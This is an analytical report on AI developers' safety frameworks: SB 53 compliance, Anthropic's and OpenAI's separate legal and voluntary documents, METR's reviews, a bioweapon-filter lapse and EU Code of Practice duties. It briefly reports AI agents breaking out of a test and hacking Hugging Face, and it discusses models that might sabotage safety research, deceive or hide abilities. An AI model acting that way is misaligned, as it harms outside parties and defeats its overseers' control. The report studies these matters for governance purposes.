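The power to write rules may turn out to be the most important difference, because it lets New York ask for more information without passing another law. The new office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Its staff will mostly have to rely on what developers send them, though, since the act does not provide for resident examiners like those at large banks.

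### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. It said this document would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

The legal document is in some ways broader. It covers cyberattacks, all four kinds of weapon in the California definition, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. GovAI points out that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic could not have dropped them so easily from a document written for SB 53, because the statute names them.

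However, version 3.0 of the policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, which is not a category in the California definition. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says in a footnote that it addresses statutory definitions in separate documents. It does not object to those definitions, and it recommended one in line with California's in its proposal for a national law (Anthropic, 2026). A court needs a cutoff it can apply to a particular case, but a risk team may do better without one if the number would distract it from worse dangers.

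### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new document also serves as the company's public summary for the EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI. It therefore covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which California's definition does not include.

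The two documents set very different thresholds for severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It omits serious injuries, which California's statute also counts, but it adopts the statute's full definition elsewhere, so the omission probably has little legal effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 60 people would count under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not the *Preparedness Framework*.

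The Frontier Governance Framework covers a lower level of harm than the Preparedness Framework, but its capability thresholds are mostly no lower. For biological weapons, its second and third tiers have nearly the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, respectively. The cyber tiers are also very similar. OpenAI chose these thresholds with thousands of deaths in mind and seems to have reused them for a law that starts at 50. A model could plausibly contribute to a smaller attack before it reached them.

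OpenAI's two documents differ more in what happens when a model crosses a threshold than in the thresholds themselves. Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and says it may approve continued development where the risk is acceptable. That implies some limit on development, but a much looser one, with no rule that requires a halt at a Critical threshold. OpenAI's strictest promise is therefore in the Preparedness Framework, which California does not directly enforce.

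Different staff also oversee the two documents. OpenAI's legal staff oversee changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and determine which updates it needs, while the Safety Advisory Group, which does risk management, oversees the Preparedness Framework. The chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the Head of Preparedness, among others, can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee sees material changes "for oversight", but OpenAI does not say that the committee has to approve them. The company also plans legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk management staff follow the Frontier Governance Framework.

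Keeping separate documents for the law and for risk resembles a bank's division between compliance and risk management. Lawyers are well qualified to judge whether a document satisfies a statute but less qualified to judge whether its thresholds are low enough. They also have a professional reason to avoid promises that could lead to a lawsuit.

### The four documents compared

| | Frontier Compliance Framework (Anthropic) | Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 3.0 (Anthropic) | Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (OpenAI) |
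|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage; automated research | Cyberattacks; the same four kinds of weapon; manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Severe harm | Has to cover the statute's 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The gravest harms, without a number | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
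| Thresholds | Tiers of capability | Four described capabilities | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | High and Critical |
| Who may change it | Anthropic, which must publish and justify material changes within 30 days | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI, under the oversight of its legal staff, with the same 30-day duty | OpenAI; the Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates |
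| Who can enforce it | California's attorney general | Anthropic's executives and board | California's attorney general, and EU authorities for European duties | OpenAI's leaders and board |

The legal documents also apply to fewer models. California counts a model as a frontier model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can apply to a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

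### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not put those measures in place, it would have to pause. The company removed this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

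Anthropic argued mainly that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses while less careful ones continue, it falls behind, can do less safety research, and may leave the world no safer. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved some demands to the recommendations, including security good enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing model weights.

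Anthropic still commits to delaying a model in two situations, but only if the model is what it calls highly capable, for instance able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead first. If it has strong evidence that the risk is contained at every competitor that has such a model or is close to having one, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment would apply in a close race with even one competitor that had not contained the risk.

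Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people thought. GovAI notes that a footnote already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. In GovAI's account, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if others did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

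SB 53 probably would not have prevented the change even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework. A developer can change its framework without the state's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published both anyway. When it introduced the Frontier Compliance Framework, it said the law ensured that companies could not abandon such commitments "quietly", but the law still allows them to do so openly.

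While the commitment was in place, legal force would have let the attorney general sue Anthropic for breaking its framework if it released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. To avoid a lawsuit, the company would have had to change the commitment first. The split removed that constraint from the Responsible Scaling Policy two months before Anthropic dropped the commitment, though nothing suggests that Anthropic separated the documents for this purpose.

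Anthropic has also revised the policy more often since the split. According to its list of versions, four took effect between September 2023 and May 2025. Version 3.0 followed, and the company had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. Frequent revision can be a sign of learning, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know which promises will still apply in six months.

### The case for two documents

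Suppose a security team wants to publish a goal of protecting its model weights against the best-resourced hackers within a year, and thinks it has an even chance of success. If the goal is in the legal framework, missing it might be a violation, so the company's lawyers will probably want to delete it or make it vaguer. In a voluntary document, the team can publish the goal and admit later if it failed. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, works this way. Anthropic describes the contents as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and grades its own progress.

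Developers may also find it easier to be candid about danger in a document without legal force. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since this would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The possibility of a lawsuit would have discouraged it further. Anthropic now says its Risk Reports will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from competitors' models.

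These reports can also tell the public more than the law requires. California receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of models. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions, and they cover internal models that it thinks pose significant extra risks.

### The case against

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers already had voluntary frameworks and that public safety required mandatory, standardized reporting. They made the frameworks enforceable but let each company decide which document counts. A company that can be sued over only one document has a reason to put as little as possible in it. OpenAI says its document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". Many of the document's sentences would be hard to enforce, such as the one saying that the company "may" ask outside experts for input.

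The security team's goal does not strictly require a second document either. A company could put goals and commitments in the same framework and label them clearly, so that it would break the law only by failing to keep a commitment. With two documents, a reader has to compare them line by line to see which promises are legally binding.

Employees face the same difficulty. An engineer on a safety team who sees her company break its voluntary policy may not have seen a violation of SB 53. The statute protects her report only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has also violated the statute or that there is a specific and substantial danger to the public. Other employment laws may help her. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate against staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but that promise is voluntary too.

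The small penalty weakens both arguments. One million dollars is less than a millionth of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic expects, so a fine is a poor reason to leave an ambitious promise out of the legal document and would do little to make the company keep it. The publicity and disclosure from a lawsuit by the attorney general would probably matter more.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk in any document, including voluntary ones. If a company wrote in its voluntary policy that it tests every model for biological risks, and knew that it did not, the attorney general could sue. The ban protects the public much less against broken promises, because a company that sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind has not made a false statement.

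If a company fully intends to keep a promise, it can make that promise enforceable by copying it into the legal document. OpenAI could do this with its rule on halting development at a Critical threshold. It could still withdraw the rule later, but it would have to publish its reasons, and the attorney general could enforce the rule until it was withdrawn.

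## Do reviews of safety frameworks check procedure or adequacy?

Reviews can check either procedure or adequacy, but developers find it easier to promise a check of procedure. Anthropic has committed to a regular procedural review, in which outsiders check whether the company carried out the steps in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In an adequacy review, reviewers judge whether those steps, and the reasoning built on them, keep risk acceptably low. Anthropic has committed to outside adequacy reviews only under narrow conditions, though it has also volunteered for some. In one of the voluntary reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the company's evidence did not establish it.

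### Two outside reviews at Anthropic

Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its safety framework. It says the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report in the past six months and that the board received its quarterly updates on complaints. Anthropic could pass even if the Risk Report badly underestimated a danger.

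External review of a Risk Report covers the reasoning itself.

| | Procedural review | External review of a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did Anthropic keep the policy's main procedural commitments? | Do the evidence and reasoning support Anthropic's view of the risk? |
| When Anthropic must hold one | About once a year | When the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |
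| Rules on independence | The reviewer must be a third party | The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice |
| Publication | Not promised | Normally public, although the trust can ask for a private review |

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is for AI progress to run at twice its previous rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with further acceleration likely. In Anthropic's example, developers normally gain a factor of three each year from computing power and another factor of three from better algorithms, or ninefold in total. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress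 into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Under this condition, a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would not trigger a mandatory external review unless it had also crossed the threshold for automated research.

The condition about redactions is easier to defend. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. When the public version is nearly complete, outsiders can criticize it without being invited to review it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that a report meets the definition, so an executive who wants to avoid a review cannot block one alone.

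Anthropic's rules on independence are fairly detailed. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and anyone above them in its hierarchy must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also must not be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers must have reasons to be candid and understand how evaluations can mislead. Anthropic says it should not choose a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with AI developers. The word "entirely" makes this standard lenient, since a firm that earned 80 percent of its income from developers would still meet it.

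An external review may also come too late to affect a decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the Risk Report when reviewers receive it, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move toward finishing external reviews before the board and the trust consider the report. Even then, the two executives would not need the reviewers' agreement.

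### METR's reviews

METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. The policy did not require either review, because Anthropic had concluded that the model was below the relevant threshold.

The first concerned sabotage, meaning the danger that a model might secretly undermine the company's work. Anthropic's policy at the time required a written case on this danger once a model crossed a certain threshold. Anthropic had admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed it, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore wrote a sabotage report without waiting for a model to cross the threshold, and gave METR an unredacted copy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more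 analysis would have helped in places.

The second review was much more critical. Anthropic had claimed in its February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail.

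The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40 percent, the survey would have shown a unanimous "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in a number.

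Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also thought that contacting only the people who gave worrying answers could bias the results, although it found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help rule the threshold in or out, which may also have influenced their answers.

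The argument had a larger gap. Even if AI could not fully replace researchers, it might run all their experiments while people chose the direction, and METR thought this could still speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous.

METR (2026) said that, from the original February report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. A reviewer checking only procedure would probably have had no complaint about the February report's argument, since Anthropic had produced an assessment and explained its reasoning.

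METR's criticism had some effect. METR wrote a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey. But METR was not fully independent. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication because the process was a pilot. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, external reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, which seems to rule out a general veto.

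METR began the second review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. Its conclusion did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. A careful review that takes two months may be out of date by the time it is published if the company has moved on to a stronger model.

### Reports of noncompliance from staff

Outside reviewers see what a company shows them, so staff may be the first to notice that the company has broken its policy. When an employee reports a suspected breach, Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and record the report and its findings. It must promptly notify the board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, without waiting for the quarterly update. It "may" also tell the public, so outsiders might never hear about a serious breach.

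AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first published version of the rules for this process. AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In that version, staff made anonymous reports through the outside service NAVEX, and reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to Anthropic's president. Anthropic has since added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which could help an engineer who is unsure what a rule means and does not want to accuse anyone.

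The process covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published. An employee who thinks a release is dangerous but cannot name a rule it breaks would have to raise the concern some other way.

Reporting internally can expose employees to retaliation. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, showing that 95 percent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside their company. That figure overstates the risk because most whistleblowers report internally first, including 75 percent of those in successful cases in 2021. The rate of retaliation among people who report internally would be more useful, and AIWI wants companies to publish it for their own systems, along with the number of reports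 they receive and the share that are anonymous. Anthropic has said it will monitor and review its system, which AIWI called a first among frontier developers.

### Lapses that Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, after the first year of the policy, and reported four gaps:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
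- It replaced some of the tasks in its autonomy evaluation without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update.
- It left some basic techniques out of some evaluations, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
- It did not design the evaluations in one domain to establish the required safety margin, which was supposed to give warning before further scaling took a model over a threshold.

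Anthropic concluded that all four gaps posed minimal risk. That seems right for the three-day delay, which Anthropic said its staff used to improve the tests. The third gap matters more, because a test that leaves out standard techniques may understate how dangerous a model is. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but it was judging its own tests. Counting breaches would treat the late test and the weak test as equally serious.

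Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months and stopped requiring a fixed margin, which it said nobody could yet estimate with confidence. It concluded from the review that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. It had a reasonable argument for the longer interval, since the old one had pushed its teams to run frequent tests when they could have been developing better ones. Still, an outside reviewer might have been slower to suggest doubling the interval after the company missed a deadline.

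A much larger lapse came to light in August 2026. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

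A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so no one could have found misuse by checking the logs. Anthropic later used one of its models to search the original transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk: 757 from the company's own teams, 378 from exercises in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

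Anthropic admitted that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk when it wrote its February report. It raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and said other such gaps were now more likely. Reviewers assessing adequacy could have asked which routes to the models had no filters, but METR's review of the February report did not cover the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it does not show whether outsiders would have found the problem.

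The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an external review of the August report, in which Anthropic disclosed all this, but did not. The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should demand one next time at the latest, and gave Anthropic credit for revealing failures that it did not have to disclose.

Anthropic asked its own model Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the report with internal documents and messages. The model took 24 minutes and noted its conflict of interest. It called the section under review largely faithful, but wrote that part of it was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident when it could have published an abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. This was a kind of adequacy review by a reviewer that was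 not independent but had better access to the company's records than most outsiders get.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February 2026, was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. It argued that this violated the framework and therefore SB 53, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

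OpenAI replied that it had complied. It reads its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines a High cyber rating with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said that the model had gone through the company's full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI based that finding on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

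Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks without help. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

The disagreement therefore combines a compliance question with a risk question. Lawyers can argue about whether the framework requires the safeguards for every model with a High cyber rating. But if OpenAI's reading is correct, whether it complied depends on how autonomous the model is. Only technical staff can estimate that, and OpenAI does not yet know how to measure it.

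The timing weakens OpenAI's position even if its reading is right. A company that explains an ambiguous rule at release has a strong incentive to choose the interpretation that allows the release. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI could have changed the text earlier and published its reasons.

On 10 February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 made binding. OpenAI published its separate legal framework in May, which would make it harder for a critic to base the same complaint on the Preparedness Framework.

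### The incentive to write vaguely

A developer that writes the rules it is reviewed against can make the review easier to pass by keeping those rules vague. Suppose one company promises to test its models every 90 days, another promises to test them regularly, and both test after 93 days. Only the first has broken its promise, although both have taken the same care. The company with the stricter promise gets the worse review, and it may adopt the vaguer wording next year.

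Anthropic's current policy is imprecise about when some reviews must happen. The company commits to "regularly" reviewing its implementation of the policy internally and to a procedural review on "approximately an annual basis", so it would be hard to call a thirteen-month gap between procedural reviews a breach.

Precise rules can be lenient too. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, which is more specific but also harder to meet. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says it changed the wording to match more closely the danger it is worried about. thezvi considered that danger a reasonable main concern,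 but worried that Anthropic would overlook other routes to such weapons.

Anthropic has also revised the threshold for automated research, which determines when an external review is mandatory. In July 2026 it specified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were greatly speeding up research while overall progress stayed constant or slowed for other reasons. It argued that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. That may be true, but a developer could then have AI doing much of its research without being required to get an external review.

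thezvi would let developers relax a rule when they have good evidence for doing so, since a company that can never relax its rules will avoid strict ones. But he wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count, and to be especially reluctant to change one in response to a pending event. Otherwise the company can find a reason to make an exception whenever a deadline approaches.

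However, a safety team can justify a request for money or computing time more easily by pointing to a specific public promise than to a general aim. Anthropic says that publishing goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap makes it easier to prioritize work that conflicts with commercial interests. Outsiders can also push for clearer wording. After readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities.

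Vague wording can also make a company's conduct harder to defend. If OpenAI's framework had clearly stated that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, the company could have answered the Midas Project by quoting that sentence. The ambiguity gave OpenAI room to release the model but also exposed it to an accusation of breaking the law.

A company may also drop a precise promise because it no longer expects to keep it. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about such constraints to commitments that a company will not follow. It also notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports and roadmaps still rely largely on self-reporting. If a company replaces a firm promise with a candid description of its practices, somebody has to check that the description is accurate and that the risk is acceptable. An adequacy review can check both, so it becomes more important as the rules loosen.

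### What new audits would test

An audit that covers only existing legal duties may miss serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules in California's SB 53. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. An auditor checking only whether OpenAI had met its reporting duties under that law might have found nothing wrong.

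Lawmakers have started to turn to outside auditors. Under Illinois's SB 315, audits begin in 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private organizations certify AI models. Certifying a model as safe enough would require a judgment of adequacy. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with the state. Enrolment can make auditors more trustworthy, but it does not determine whether they check procedure or adequacy.

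An audit of procedure could have overlooked the missing filters at Anthropic. The auditor might have asked for the company's policy on filters and for evidence that staff had approved it. To find the gap, the auditor would have needed a list of every way to reach the models, including through contractors, and permission to send test questions through each one. An audit law that requires only a check against the developer's own framework gives the auditor little reason to ask for either.

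The White House Accord of September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, alongside internal controls and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but it is voluntary, and no court can make a company follow its auditor's advice.

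## How do AI developers organize compliance with EU rules on general-purpose AI?

Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The code asks them to divide responsibility for severe risks among the board, the executives who run research and products, a separate risk executive, and auditors. OpenAI has made an Irish subsidiary legally responsible for its models in the EU, although it builds them elsewhere.

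### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to providers, which are roughly the companies that develop a model and put it on the European market. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and show it to the authorities on request
- tell companies that build the model into their own products what it can and cannot do
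- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. They also have to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, that they have such a model. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, and the Commission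 can add others. That is a tenth of the computing power that brings a developer under California's law.

A compliance officer can check most of these duties by confirming that the company has taken a specific step, such as publishing a summary of its training data. But assessing and mitigating a systemic risk requires judging how dangerous the model is, which is a risk manager's job.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

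### What signing the Code changes

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter is for those whose models have systemic risk.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, six have signed the whole Code and xAI has signed one chapter. The other five, Meta, Nvidia, G42, Magic and Naver, are not on the list, though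 some of them may not have a model that falls under the stricter rules.

Providers may "rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not prove that they obey the law. Only a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard) would give them a legal presumption that they comply. The advantage of signing is mainly practical. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it will focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories also expected smaller fines.

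A company that has not signed the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. It has to report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and is expected to explain why they are enough. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Meta has not signed, but its compliance staff may still have to work through the Code line by line. They can also expect more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about what Meta does.

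A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time but cannot withdraw from the AI Act.

### From safety framework to incident report

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out five main steps for companies. Companies can usually decide who does the work, so the third column below lists the staff best suited to each step.

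| Step | Main work | Likely staff | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Set out how the company assesses risks, which risks it accepts and who is responsible | Risk managers draft it, compliance staff compare it with the Code, and executives or the board approve it | Approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release |
| Identification and analysis | Find the systemic risks, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is | Evaluation and security teams, with risk managers | Before release, and again when something important changes |
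| Acceptance decision | Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Executives, advised by risk managers | Before continuing with development, release or use |
| Model report | Justify the decision to the AI Office | Risk managers write it, and compliance staff check and submit it | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Incident reports | Explain what happened and what the company is doing about it | Security staff investigate, and compliance staff report | Between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |

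The company must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of the framework's approval. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far. At least once a year after release, the company must assess whether it followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks. It must do so sooner if it has reason to doubt either.

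Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, and the listed examples include risks to public mental health and the concentration of power. Most developers had not promised in their own frameworks to look for other risks.

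The analysis must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or with a score such as "moderate".

The company decides what is acceptable by setting risk tiers based on what its models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also needs a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some abilities, the model may improve later, and attackers may get around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must fix the problem before it continues with development, release or use. It may have to withdraw a model that customers already have.

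In the model report, the company justifies in detail its decision to go ahead and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can see more than the scores. The company can deliver the full report late only if it has already given the AI Office an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith.

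Samwald and colleagues list access to additional tools among the reasons to update a model report. If the company itself gives the model new tools, and this undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, it must reassess the risks and finish updating the report before releasing the new version. Under the Code, the compliance officer in the invented release case could have cited this clause.

Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies) and affordances (what its setup lets it do, such as through tools) have not changed. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises only to decide every six months whether to update, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. If a model gains a web browser,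 its affordances have changed and this exception does not apply, but OpenAI could still consider an update unnecessary if it thinks the model's capabilities are much the same. OpenAI separately promises an update when a change seriously undermines its case for the model's safety, and its full framework, which is not public, may be stricter.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. The company has two days if its model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must send updates every four weeks and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. The cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks, so it seems to cover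 events like the July attack on Hugging Face, which California's reporting rules did not cover. Lawyers could still argue about how far the reporting duty extends to unreleased models.

### Commitment 8 and the separate risk executive

Commitment 8 is the part of the Code closest to a bank's three lines model. It defines four responsibilities for systemic risk and, for each, describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient.

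| Responsibility | What it involves | Sufficient arrangement | Equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | Board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run research or product development, with managers below them | First line |
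| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking this work, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one top executive who does not run research or product development | Second line |
| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or a similar person or subcommittee, supported by internal audit and, where appropriate, outsiders | Third line |

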